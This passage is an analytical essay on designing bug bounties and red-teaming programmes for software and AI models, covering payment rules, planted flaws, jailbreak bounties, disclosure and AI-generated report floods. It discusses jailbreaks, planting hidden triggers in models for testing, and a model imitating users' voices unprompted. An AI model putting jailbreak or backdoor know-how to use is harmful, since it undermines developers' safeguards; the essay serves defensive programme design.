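If researchers differ in ability, no single prize can match the VCG outcome. Suppose Ana succeeds 60% of the time and Ben 30%, with costs spread as before. Gersbach and colleagues show that the abler researcher will accept higher costs, which is the right direction. But the prize would have to be $96,600 to give Ana the right incentive and $61,100 to give it to Ben. Ben's figure is lower because when he finds the flaw, Ana has often found it too, so more of his expected winnings come at her expense. The best single prize, about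 $92,000, still comes within about $400 of the maximum net gain of $31,300, which is too little to justify abandoning a simple rule.

Prizes are harder to set when there are several flaws of unknown worth. The efficient prize for a flaw depends on both the harm it could do and how easily others would find it. Suppose two researchers each look for two flaws, each worth $100,000. If each researcher finds the first flaw 90% of the time, its prize should be about $18,200, because a second search for it adds little. If each finds the other flaw only 10% of the time, its prize should be about $94,700. A severity table would pay the same for both, so researchers would search too much for the easy flaw and neglect the hard one. The VCG payment would discount the easy flaw automatically. To post the right prizes, the developer would have to know how hard its flaws were to find before anyone had found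 them.

### A reward that rises until someone claims it

Under all the rules so far, researchers search at the same time, which wastes effort when a flaw is hard to find. Suppose a flaw is worth $1 million, and any number of researchers could each spend $9,000 on a 1% chance of finding it. If they search one at a time and stop at the first success, they need 100 searches on average, for an expected net gain of $100,000. If they must all decide at once, the best number of searchers is 11, and the expected net gain is only $5,700. Adding more searchers would raise the chance of success, but they would duplicate each other's work too often. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* uses an example of this kind to show that simultaneous search can lose almost all of the possible gain.

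The paper is about buyers who have to pay to inspect an item before they can buy it. Its solution is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Each buyer has a "strike price", the highest price at which inspecting would still be worthwhile, and inspects only once the price has fallen to that level or below. By then they know they can have the item at that price or less, and if someone else buys it before they inspect, they have spent nothing.

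In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment analyses Schechter's proposal to offer testers a reward that grows until someone reports a flaw, and describes it as a reverse Dutch auction. After each report, the reward returns to its starting level. The current reward is also a rough measure of security, because no one has yet reported a flaw for that amount.

Suppose a developer offers a reward that rises over time to a maximum of $100,000. Searching costs Ana $30,000 and Ben $40,000, and each has an even chance of success, so Ana breaks even at a reward of $60,000 and Ben at $80,000. Ana can therefore search before it is worthwhile for Ben to do so. If she succeeds, she claims the reward and Ben saves his $40,000. If she fails, the reward keeps rising and Ben searches. The developer doesn't need to know the researchers' costs or verify that Ana's search failed. Ana also has no reason to find the flaw early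 and delay reporting it, because she can wait to search until the reward is high enough that she would claim it immediately.

With costs spread from $0 to $60,000, searching in order of cost would yield a net gain of about $35,900, compared with $29,400 for the best simultaneous rule. The paper proves that a Dutch auction achieves the efficient order when participants are alike in advance and their information is independent. If participants differ, the auction still guarantees at least 63% of the greatest possible gain.

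Dynamic VCG could achieve the efficient order even when participants differ, but the paper gives two reasons to doubt that anyone would use it. Participants would have to describe the full range of values they might discover and how likely each is, which people find hard to do reliably. Much of what they report would also affect only what their rivals pay, so they would lose nothing by getting that part wrong.

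To illustrate the second objection, suppose Ben can search for $20,000 and goes first, with Ana next in line. Her place depends only on her cost divided by her chance of success, so reporting $30,000 and 50% puts her in the same place as reporting $6,000 and 10%. But if Ben finds the flaw, the developer deducts the net gain Ana would have produced, which is $20,000 if she reported $30,000 and 50%, but only $4,000 if she reported $6,000 and 10%. Ana can therefore raise Ben's payment from $80,000 to $96,000 at no cost to herself, and they can share the difference. The paper adds that dynamic VCG mechanisms have many equilibria, nearly all of them inefficient.

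An even simpler option in the paper is a fixed posted price, offered to each buyer in turn. It guarantees half of the greatest possible gain if the seller knows how buyers' values are distributed. But the seller has to guess the right price, whereas a moving price reveals it.

The practical advantage of the moving price may be modest. In simulations based on the market for start-up companies, a simultaneous second-price auction lost about 3% of the possible gain, while the Dutch auction lost 0.01%. The simultaneous auction's loss reached 50% only with twenty bidders, very high inspection costs and almost no advance information about values. Searches for rare flaws may well resemble that extreme case more than the start-up market.

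Time is the larger obstacle, because the theory treats an inspection as instantaneous. If a search takes 30 days, the reward must take at least that long to rise from Ana's $60,000 to Ben's $80,000, or Ben will start before Ana has finished. At that pace, it takes 150 days to rise from zero to $100,000, and attackers can look for the same flaw during that time. A rising reward therefore seems better suited to testing before release, when delay exposes nobody to attack.

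### Planting a flaw for researchers to find

A developer may also be unable to promise a large enough prize. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest that the developer plant a flaw of its own and reward researchers for finding that too. A dollar offered for the planted flaw attracts more searchers than a dollar offered for a real one, because the planted flaw certainly exists, while a real one may not, and the developer can make it easy to find. Gersbach et al. prove that one planted flaw is enough, and that it helps only when the prize budget is too small to attract as many searchers as the developer wants.

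In the paper's example with two researchers, scaled up to dollars, a real flaw would be worth $200,000 to the developer but has only a 50% chance of existing. Searching costs each researcher between $0 and $100,000, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. With $50,000 to offer and no planted flaw, the developer expects a profit of $8,800. If it offers about $34,000 for the real flaw and $16,000 for a planted one that every searcher finds, its expected profit rises to $11,100. It could expect the same profit without a planted flaw by promising $94,100 for the real one. The same people would search in both cases, so planting a flaw reduces the amount the developer has to promise but not the amount it expects to pay.

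The assumption that one search covers both the planted flaw and the real one is weak. A researcher who finds an easy planted flaw early can collect $16,000 and stop searching. The model rules this out by treating search as all or nothing, which is also why the easiest possible planted flaw works best in the model. In practice, finding the planted flaw would have to take about as much work as finding a real one.

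Researchers also need to trust the developer, which could promise a planted flaw that doesn't exist, or call a real find the planted one to pay less for it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske describe three remedies:

- The developer gives participants an encrypted copy of the planted flaw at the start, and a trusted third party releases the keys at the end.
- It publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed envelope whose contents it cannot change later, and opens it after the search.
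- It uses a zero-knowledge proof to show at the outset that the flaw exists without revealing where it is. This is technically the most demanding option.

The first two can also cover a flaw that the developer plants only with some known probability. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, which summarises an earlier version of *Crowdsearch*, notes that planting a flaw this way can be the better choice once the developer takes its payouts into account.

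Planted flaws may be more useful for estimating how many people are searching. If a serious searcher has an even chance of finding the planted flaw and six people report it, about twelve people have probably searched seriously. The developer needs this estimate when it sets a prize. It can also look first at reports from people who found the planted flaw, since they have shown some skill.

The proposal is for software, where a developer can insert a faulty block of code and later remove it. In an AI model, the developer might train in a hidden trigger or leave a gap in the safeguards. Either could have unintended side effects, and attackers could exploit the gap if it were in the live product. Using a separate copy of the model for testing would avoid the risk of attack.

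### Paying for time

The alternative to paying for results is to hire people to search. In AI this usually means contracted red teaming, in which a developer hires outsiders to attack a system and record what they find. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company chooses testers based on the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them instructions and an interface, and turns their findings into repeatable tests. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human testers set time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks.

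Hiring gives the developer control over who searches and when. In the running example, it can hire exactly one person, or hire Ben only after Ana has failed, which raises the expected net gain from $20,000 to $30,000. A contract can also pay Ana for a failed search, which a bounty does not do even when her failure provides useful information by showing that a flaw is probably too hard for Ben to bother with.

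Contracts also suit searches for problems that nobody has defined. Whoever posts a bounty has to define in advance what counts as a flaw, while Ahmad and colleagues report that testers looking for new risks often receive open-ended instructions. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. A contract can also give outsiders access to a model before its safeguards are complete, although some of what they find will be out of date by release.

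The drawback is that a person on a fixed fee has little reason to work hard. Suppose token work would cost Ana $5,000 and give her a 5% chance of finding the flaw, while a proper search would cost her $30,000 and give her a 50% chance. If the developer can't tell which she did, it has to add a bonus of at least $55,600 for finding the flaw to make the extra $25,000 of work worthwhile for her. A bounty alone would cover her costs at $60,000, so paying a fixed fee barely lowers the reward the developer must offer for a find.

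Developers can monitor testers more easily with AI systems than with most software, so the search for flaws is not fully covert. A researcher can take a downloaded program apart at home, but someone testing a hosted model has to send each attempt through the developer's servers. From the query logs, the developer can see how many attempts a tester made, how varied they were and how the tester responded to partial success. Testers also document their work, often by submitting their prompts with the model's answers and a judgement of the risk.

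Logs have to be very informative to replace a bonus. If the developer withholds Ana's $30,000 fee when it detects token work, she will do the proper search only if the developer would detect token work at least five times out of six. Logs don't record hours spent thinking or practising on another model, and if the developer judges effort by the number of queries, researchers will just send more queries. An expert who reads a sample of the attempts is harder to fool, but this takes staff time.

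Many developers combine hired testers with a public bounty, but the hired testers can discourage outside researchers from searching. Suppose the developer in the running example offers a $100,000 prize to two researchers with private costs, and also hires an expert who has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and can't win the prize. If the developer pays the outsiders only when the expert fails, their expected payment halves and fewer of them search. Adding the expert therefore raises the chance of discovery only from 57% to 67%. A weaker expert can even lower it, in cases like the one where a third invitee made discovery less likely. If the developer instead opened the bounty only after the expert had failed, and told the researchers so, the chance would rise to 79%, but the flaw would stay open for longer.

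## Getting flaws reported rather than sold, published or kept

Once a researcher has found a flaw, the effort of searching is already spent, so what they do next depends only on their options for using the flaw. They can report it, sell it, publish it or keep it for later. The earlier proof that researchers disclose everything under the VCG payment assumed that they could only report a flaw or stay silent, and that silence earned nothing. The payment formula leaves out what researchers could gain by selling, publishing or keeping a flaw, so a rule that leads to the right amount of search may still fail to get the flaw reported.

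### What else a finder can do

Suppose Ana has found the $100,000 flaw and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben has already reported it. Duplicates earn nothing under VCG, so she expects $50,000 from reporting. If a buyer offers her $60,000 and she cares only about money, she sells.

Society loses much more than the $10,000 Ana gains. The $100,000 is an average that allows for the chance that attackers never find the flaw. Suppose an attack would do $300,000 of harm, and attackers had a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw unaided. If Ana sells the flaw to an attacker, the attack is certain unless Ben has reported it, so the sale does $150,000 of harm on average.

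The developer could outbid the buyer by paying a sole finder more than $120,000, or by keeping the $100,000 reward and adding more than $20,000 for a duplicate. Either change would also make a find worth more than $60,000 to Ben, even if he expected Ana to search. He would then profit from spending $30,000 on a search that adds only $25,000 in value. If searching cost him $35,000, the developer could raise the value of a find to $65,000, outbidding the buyer without giving Ben a reason to search.

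A cheaper remedy is to remove Ana's doubt. If she knows the developer has used registration to keep Ben out, she expects the full $100,000 and turns the buyer down.

A finder is more likely to sell a flaw to a buyer under a prize for the first report than under VCG. With the $82,800 prize from the previous section, Ana would expect only $41,400 from reporting. If a contest instead drew the winner at random from everyone who found the flaw, she would expect $62,100 and report it. If she thought there was a 20% chance that the developer would wrongly reject her report, her expected payment under VCG would fall from $50,000 to $40,000.

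Such offers are plausible, at least for conventional software. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Allodi showing that exploit prices in underground markets are comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. Many researchers would refuse to sell to criminals at any price, but far fewer would object to publishing.

Publication is often the only reward for finding a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies and found eleven AI companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks. Only three of the eleven accepted jailbreaks as eligible reports, and 36% of the 264 had no public reporting channel. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media, and link this to reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find.

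Other finders keep a flaw because it is useful to them or because they hope for a better price. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. By late July, OpenAI (2026) had doubled the reward for the same model. A researcher who found a jailbreak in April and foresaw the increase would have expected to gain by waiting if they thought the chance of someone else claiming the reward first was below 50%. A developer could remove this incentive by promising to pay earlier finders the difference whenever it raises a reward.

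### A race between researchers and attackers

Even if every researcher reports what they find, an attacker may find the flaw first. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang model this race in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*. The developer first chooses a release date and separate bounties for severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers see these choices, then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. A researcher receives the bounty and some recognition, while an attacker profits from exploiting the flaw.

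Researchers and attackers each work harder when their own reward rises and less hard when more people are searching. Attackers don't consider the bounty when deciding how hard to search, so raising it doesn't change their effort. It lowers their chance of finding a flaw first only by making researchers work harder.

If effort costs both sides the same, the bounty for severe flaws that maximises the developer's profit is

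p = ½ × (L + b − r) − ½ × c × (n + m)(n + m − 1) / (mK),

where L is the developer's loss from an attack, b is the attacker's profit, r is what recognition is worth to a researcher, n and m are the numbers of researchers and attackers, and K is the chance that the product still contains a severe flaw at release. The cost of effort e is ½ce², where e lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana races one attacker to a flaw that certainly exists. An attack would cost the developer $100,000 and earn the attacker $40,000. Recognition is worth $20,000 to Ana. With c at $40,000, full effort would cost either of them $20,000. The formula gives a bounty of $20,000. The table shows how the result changes with the attacker's profit and the value of recognition to Ana.

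| Situation | Bounty | Chance that Ana is first | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | $0 | 37.5% | $62,500 |
| Best bounty | $20,000 | 50% | $60,000 |
| Best bounty, attacker's profit $60,000 | $30,000 | 44% | $69,400 |
| Best bounty, recognition worth $30,000 | $15,000 | 53% | $54,800 |
| Best bounty, no recognition | $30,000 | 44% | $69,400 |

The best bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of profit to the attacker and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of recognition. It falls by only half the value of the recognition because the developer uses the other half to increase Ana's total reward, which leads her to put more effort into searching. Public acknowledgements, leaderboards and credit in vulnerability catalogues can supply recognition, though they cost something to run.

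The bounty saves the developer only $2,500 here, but that figure assumes Ana does no damage if she finds the flaw without a bounty programme. She might publish it before the developer has a repair. If that cost the developer $20,000, the programme would save it another $7,500, because Ana would find the flaw first 37.5% of the time. The developer gets this extra saving only if Ana obeys the programme's disclosure rules, as *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* assumes everyone who joins does.

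In the model, an invitation-only programme works best when it invites fewer researchers than there are attackers. With ten attackers, the best number is about five, because each extra researcher lowers the others' chances of winning, which reduces their effort.

Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about reporting. First, someone always finds the flaw, so a bounty can change who finds it first but not whether it is found. Second, researchers never sell flaws and attackers never report them. The attacker's profit therefore raises the best bounty because it makes attackers work harder, not because it might tempt Ana to sell.

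### Would-be attackers who change sides

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in *Management Science*, lets people choose between reporting and attacking. Hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing a flaw. The developer posts one reward for everyone and also searches for the flaw itself. The reward sorts hackers into three groups:

- people with little to gain from an attack, who would not have searched without the bounty;
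- would-be attackers for whom the bounty is worth more than an attack;
- attackers with so much to gain that they attack anyway.

A bounty benefits the developer in two ways. It turns the second group from attackers into researchers (attack diversion), and it lets outsiders take over part of the search and compete with the remaining attackers (protection delegation). Diversion can make a bounty worthwhile even if the developer's own staff are better at finding flaws than the people it pays.

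But more participants can make the programme less attractive to the developer. Suppose that without a bounty, the developer's staff would find a flaw first 60% of the time and a would-be attacker 40% of the time. If each attack costs the developer $100,000, its expected loss is $40,000. A $60,000 bounty that persuades the would-be attacker to report the flaw instead cuts the expected cost to $24,000. Now suppose the bounty also attracts hobbyists, who would never have attacked. They find the flaw first 50% of the time, the would-be attacker 20% and the staff 30%. The developer then pays the bounty 70% of the time, at an expected cost of $42,000, which is more than the $40,000 it would expect to lose with no programme.

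The hobbyists mostly earn money for flaws that the staff would have found. Having to pay them the same reward as everyone else discourages the developer from offering enough to win over people with more to gain from an attack. One remedy is to pay less for reports that take less skill. The paper cites Apple, which in 2019 capped the payment for reports with only a basic demonstration of a flaw at half the maximum for a working exploit.

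Hobbyists are more useful when some attackers can't be persuaded to report flaws, because the hobbyists may find a flaw before those attackers do. The paper concludes that a bounty always improves security overall, even though it can lead the remaining attackers to search harder. They may do so because the developer, facing fewer threats, searches less itself, which gives them a better chance of finding a flaw first. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, by contrast, attackers' effort doesn't depend on the bounty.

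As in the earlier prize model, developers tend to offer less than would be best for society, here partly because they ignore the value of turning people away from harmful work. A regulator could subsidise bounties, which leads the developer to search less itself, or fine companies for breaches, which leads it to search more. Subsidies are the better choice if outsiders are better than the developer's own staff at finding flaws, and fines are better if the staff are.

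### Collusion, split reports and threats

A payment rule can also fail when finders do report, because they may coordinate their reports or divide up what they found. The payment rules are exposed in different ways:

| Payment rule | Finders of the same flaw collude | A finder recruits others to report it too | A finder splits one finding into several reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payment | Yes, by hiding a duplicate | No | Only across accounts, when the parts are worth little separately |
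| Prize for the first report | No | No | Yes, if each part counts as a flaw |
| Equal shares or a random draw | No | Yes | Yes, if each part counts as a flaw |
| Reward that rises until claimed | Yes, by agreeing to wait | No | Yes, by holding parts back |

As earlier sections showed, hiding a duplicate pays under VCG but not under a prize for the first report. When the reward rises over time, competition makes finders claim it early. If Ana and Ben have both found the same flaw, each would normally rush to report it, but they could agree to wait until the reward reached its maximum, leaving the flaw unfixed in the meantime.

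Collusion does less harm if it begins before the search. Ana and Ben could form a team, decide together who searches, and share the earnings. Under VCG or a $100,000 prize, the team would expect to gain $20,000 from one search and $15,000 from two, the same as society, so it would choose one. Collusion is harmful when the deal covers only the reports and each of them decides separately whether to search. A developer can therefore let people register as teams, as long as it treats each team as one participant.

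Paying for duplicates creates the opposite temptation, which is to recruit others to report the same flaw. If Ana and Ben are due to share $100,000 equally, Ana can have a friend report the flaw too. The money is then split three ways, and she and the friend together get about $66,700 instead of the $50,000 Ana would have received. A random draw has the same weakness, since more reports mean more chances to win. Under VCG, the friend's report would make Ana's a duplicate, and she would lose the payment.

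Splitting one flaw into several reports is most profitable when the developer pays a fixed amount per report. If one change to the safeguards closes fifty jailbreaks and each earns $5,000, the developer pays $250,000 for a repair worth $100,000. Paying once per repair prevents this, but the developer may not know which reports share a cause until it has investigated them. It could pay part of the reward when it confirms a report and the rest after the repair. If the reward rises over time and resets after each claim, a finder gains little by submitting all the parts at once, but can hold some back until the reward has risen again.

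A finder can also threaten to publish the flaw unless the developer pays more. This can happen under any rule that lets the two sides bargain after the find, including VCG if the developer sets the repair's value itself. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it over a flaw that could have led to a data breach, when the highest reward listed in its public programme was $10,000. The payment showed later finders that a threat could earn far more than the programme offered.

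A posted bounty makes it easier to refuse, provided the developer never departs from it. Under VCG, an independent judge can also make it easier by comparing the outcome of Ana's report with what would have happened if she had found nothing. If the judge instead compared it with what could happen if she sold the flaw, she would receive $300,000 rather than $100,000 when Ben had not reported it. Someone searching alone with a 50% chance of success would then expect $150,000 for a search that adds $50,000 in expected value, and researchers would have a reason to seek out dangerous buyers.

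### Legal protection

Reporting a flaw means admitting to testing the system, possibly in ways that its terms of use or the law forbid. If Ana fears a 5% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $200,000, reporting is worth $10,000 less to her. Keeping quiet carries little risk. The drone maker DJI, for example, once threatened legal action against a hacker who was trying to report a flaw through its bounty programme. Anonymous reporting would reduce the fear, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of twelve reporting systems allowed it.

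A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who test a system in good faith. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. That policy covers research on model behaviour less clearly, and in January 2026 HackerOne launched a separate safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the others.

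The value of the promise depends on who decides what counts as good faith. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm and to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. HackerOne excludes research conducted for extortion, so a researcher who demands money to stay silent loses the protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved the decision for themselves. It also proposed a technical safe harbour that would stop companies from closing the accounts of good-faith researchers. Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a model's usage rules, and researchers who lose their accounts can no longer reproduce what they found.

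Legal protection for researchers can lower the bounty a developer has to pay. If selling a flaw carries $10,000 of legal risk and reporting it carries none, a buyer's $60,000 is worth only $50,000 to the finder. But if attackers can also claim that they were testing in good faith, the protection makes attacks less risky too. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* shows that it can then leave the developer worse off, and suggests protecting only researchers who identify themselves while testing. Amazon, for example, asks participants to include account information in their network traffic. Developers of hosted models could easily identify researchers by registering research accounts.

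### Confidentiality and deadlines

Confidentiality clauses stop researchers from publishing, but also take away some of the recognition that publication would bring. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biological jailbreak programme covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. In the race example, removing all recognition raised the developer's expected cost by about $9,400.

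That may be justified to keep a working biological jailbreak secret. But the developer could publish the researcher's name, the date and the flaw's severity without revealing the method. For less dangerous flaws, it could allow a full account after the repair. Nine of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow some form of public disclosure.

An agreement without an end date also weakens researchers' bargaining position after they sign, because they can't publish the evidence if the developer rejects a report or never repairs the flaw. People who already have a jailbreak and want recognition may therefore prefer to publish it than join.

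A deadline after which the researcher may publish gives the developer a reason to repair the flaw sooner. Suppose a flaw does $1,000 of harm a day, and the developer bears a fifth of it. Repairing the flaw in 30 days instead of 90 would cost an extra $20,000 and prevent $60,000 of harm, but would save the developer only $12,000, so it takes the full 90 days. With a 30-day deadline, the developer would finish in time if publication of the unrepaired flaw would cost it more than another $8,000. The deadline applies whether or not the developer pays the researcher, unlike a threat to publish unless paid.

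Evidence from conventional software supports giving developers a limited time to fix flaws before disclosure. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* cites a 2010 study in which Arora and colleagues found that disclosure led companies to release patches sooner. But Guo and colleagues cite simulations, also by Arora and colleagues, that suggest immediate disclosure is not the best policy. One compromise is to announce early that a flaw exists and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero began a trial of this in 2025, announcing the existence of each new flaw within about a week of telling the company responsible.

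Disclosure deadlines designed for software may be too short for flaws that require a developer to retrain a model. If the developer can't fix the flaw in time, publishing it at the deadline only alerts attackers to it. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models need a common publication date, because publishing as soon as one company has fixed its model would expose the other companies' users.

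## Paying when AI makes searching and submitting cheap

The payment rules described so far are based on the assumption that searching is expensive, and they leave out the cost of checking reports. AI tools have made both harder to defend. Since 2025, researchers have been able to find many real flaws at far lower cost, and anyone can produce a long, convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

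### More reports, good and bad

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, went through both changes within a few months. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the bounty would stop at the end of January. According to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, curl had received seven AI-generated reports within sixteen hours. According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty encouraged people to "make up" problems in bad faith.

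The invalid reports then dwindled, but the total kept growing. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. About 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI flood, and almost all showed signs of AI help. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

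Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were inventing problems. But people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the improvement. Not every programme has benefited. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty programme until at least early 2027. Google's explanation, quoted by ITPro, was that automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid.

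Large companies offer clearer evidence that real flaws now take less effort to find. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in its September update. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite Mozilla's count of 271 bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model identified for a single version of Firefox. They argue that the scarce resource is now the work of checking reports and shipping repairs.

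For example, suppose an AI tool generates 100 candidate reports at $1 each, checking each one costs $200, and five are real. Each real flaw then costs $4,020 to find, and making generation free would save only $20. If 15 of the 100 were real, the cost per real flaw would fall to $1,340.

### How programmes responded

Most programmes responded by making it harder to submit. Oyama and colleagues collected the new rules, which differ in how they treat a newcomer who has found a real flaw.

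| Programme | Rule | Effect on a newcomer with a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid report | A wait, if they have several flaws to report |
| Cantina | A deposit for each report, lost if the report is spam or low-effort AI work | They need money in advance |
| Code4rena | A cap on reports that depends on the researcher's record | A low cap until they build a record |
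| GitHub | A working demonstration of every flaw | More work before they can report |
| Node.js | No reports from new researchers without a record on HackerOne | They cannot use the programme |

Google changed its prices instead. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, it cut the base reward for memory-safety bugs in its Chrome browser to $500, and researchers noted that some Chrome rewards were a tenth of what they had been. It also raised the top Android reward, for an attack on a Pixel phone's security chip, from $1 million to $1.5 million. It gave priority to Android flaws of kinds that are difficult for AI tools. Chrome reports were to be short and include working proof, because Google's own tools could now write the explanations.

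### Charging for the cost of checking

The VCG payment can take account of checking costs. If T(R) is the cost of checking all the reports in R, researcher i should receive

[W(R) − T(R)] − [W(R₋ᵢ) − T(R₋ᵢ)].

If every check costs $200, a researcher receives the value that their reports add, minus $200 for each report. The only person to report a $100,000 flaw receives $99,800. An invalid report adds nothing, so its sender pays $200. The sender of a duplicate also pays $200 if the developer needs a full check to recognise it.

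This gives researchers a simple rule for when to submit. If a report has a chance p of being both valid and new, and the repair would be worth B, the researcher expects to gain p × B − $200. They should therefore submit when

p > $200 / B.

The threshold is 0.2% for a $100,000 flaw, 4% for a $5,000 flaw and 40% for a $500 flaw. A report is worth the developer's time under the same condition, so researchers send exactly the reports that the developer should check. Researchers often know things that the developer doesn't, such as whether an AI tool tested its claim or only guessed, and the charge gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Without the charge, someone who can write reports for free has a reason to send every candidate that has any chance of being valid.

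The right charge depends on how much work a report takes to check. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), its Chrome team used to spend between 5 and 30 minutes or more on each security report, so $200 may be too high for a simple browser bug. It may be too low for a biological jailbreak that staff must run dozens of times and show to a specialist. A developer could charge $5 for a report with a script that its systems can run automatically, and $200 for one that a person has to read. At $5, any report with more than a 1% chance of revealing a $500 flaw is worth checking. Google now automates much of this work for Chrome, including filtering out spam, reproducing bugs and assigning them to staff, and estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month.

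Charging submitters the full cost of checking a report can be too much when the bounty is less than the flaw is worth. If a flaw is worth $20,000 and a report costs $200 to check, society gains from checking any report with more than a 1% chance of being right. But if the bounty is $5,000, a $200 charge deters everyone whose chance is below 4%. A $50 charge would restore the 1% threshold. The charge should be the same fraction of the checking cost as the bounty is of the flaw's value.

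### Deposits, cash and wrong rejections

The easiest way to collect the charge is a deposit that researchers get back if their report is valid. Refunding the deposit without also deducting $200 from the reward makes the rule slightly too lenient. With a $500 reward, researchers submit when their report has more than a 29% chance of being valid, instead of 40%. With a $5,000 reward, the threshold hardly changes.

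Stuart Schechter, who proposed the reward that rises until someone reports a flaw, also suggested in 2002 that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags objected in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* that this would keep many hackers from submitting, and noted that nobody had adopted it. Cantina's deposits now come close to Schechter's proposal, but Cantina refunds them when it rejects a report made in good faith. The refunds spare testers who make honest mistakes, but they also weaken testers' reason to check reports carefully, because carelessness can look like an honest mistake.

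A researcher without savings may be unable to afford to submit reports, even if they would be profitable on average. If ten reports are charged $200 each and each has a 10% chance of earning $5,000, the expected gain is $3,000 after charges. But there is a 35% chance that all ten fail and the researcher loses $2,000. Deposits also tie up money while the developer checks the reports, so someone with $1,000 can have only five reports pending at $200 each, however good they are.

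The developer could instead deduct charges from future rewards. But people who never earn a reward would never pay, and they could open a new account whenever their debts grew. The developer could also give each verified person a few free reports, though Oyama and colleagues point out that identity checks shut out researchers in some countries.

Wrong rejections discourage researchers more through the lost reward than through the lost deposit. In the running example, if the developer wrongly rejected more than about 40% of valid reports, Ana could no longer expect to recover her $30,000 cost and would give up searching, even with no rival.

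Flaws in model behaviour are especially easy to reject by mistake. If a jailbreak works half the time, a checker who tries it three times has a one in eight chance of wrongly rejecting it. Ten attempts would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand. Demanding more proof can also leave valid reports unpaid. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no bounty, because the checkers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

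Whoever keeps the forfeited deposits makes money by rejecting reports. Giving the deposits to a charity would remove that incentive without changing how much researchers stand to lose. Researchers also need a way to appeal, perhaps by paying for a second check and getting that fee back if it shows they were right.

### Getting researchers to check their own findings

A charge also affects how much researchers check their findings before submitting. In Laszka and colleagues' model, researchers divide their time between finding possible flaws and validating them. If a bounty pays only for valid reports and charges nothing for invalid ones, researchers spend no time on validation, because submitting everything earns the same money for less work.

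The paper compares three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only researchers whose reports are valid often enough, a rate limit caps how many reports each researcher may send, and a charge applies to each invalid report. In the main numerical example, a valid report is worth ten times the cost of checking it, and one candidate in five is real. The paper then adds a second group of researchers, who take eight times as long as the first group to validate the same number of findings.

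| Remedy | Developer's gain, one group | Developer's gain, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best with two groups because each researcher can decide how much validation is worth doing, while the other rules push everyone towards one standard. The rate limit is also risky because the developer can easily set it so low that it suppresses valid reports or so high that it has no effect.

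Validation takes time that researchers could have spent searching. In the one-group example, Laszka and colleagues' formulas imply that charging researchers the full checking cost eliminates invalid reports but reduces valid ones by 29%. A charge of about a sixth of the checking cost would have the same effect, because these researchers can validate quickly. A small deposit might therefore be enough to prevent invalid reports from researchers with good tools.

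If the developer kept the same bounty and charged the full cost, the slower group would stop searching altogether, because the bounty is only about a fifth of what a valid report is worth and is too small to justify paying that charge. Society would lose by this, since the group's work would still be worth more than it costs.

### When anti-spam rules drive good researchers away

A charge on each report costs accurate researchers relatively little. At $200 a report, a researcher whose reports are valid 90% of the time pays about $222 for each valid one, while a researcher whose reports are valid 5% of the time pays $4,000. Requirements such as a working demonstration add work for every researcher, including the best.

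Oyama and colleagues study what happens when such requirements discourage skilled people. They take the race between researchers and attackers from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* and add a cost of taking part, along with a triage burden on the developer for each unit of search effort. Researchers join until another one would only break even. Attackers don't submit reports, so the requirements don't apply to them.

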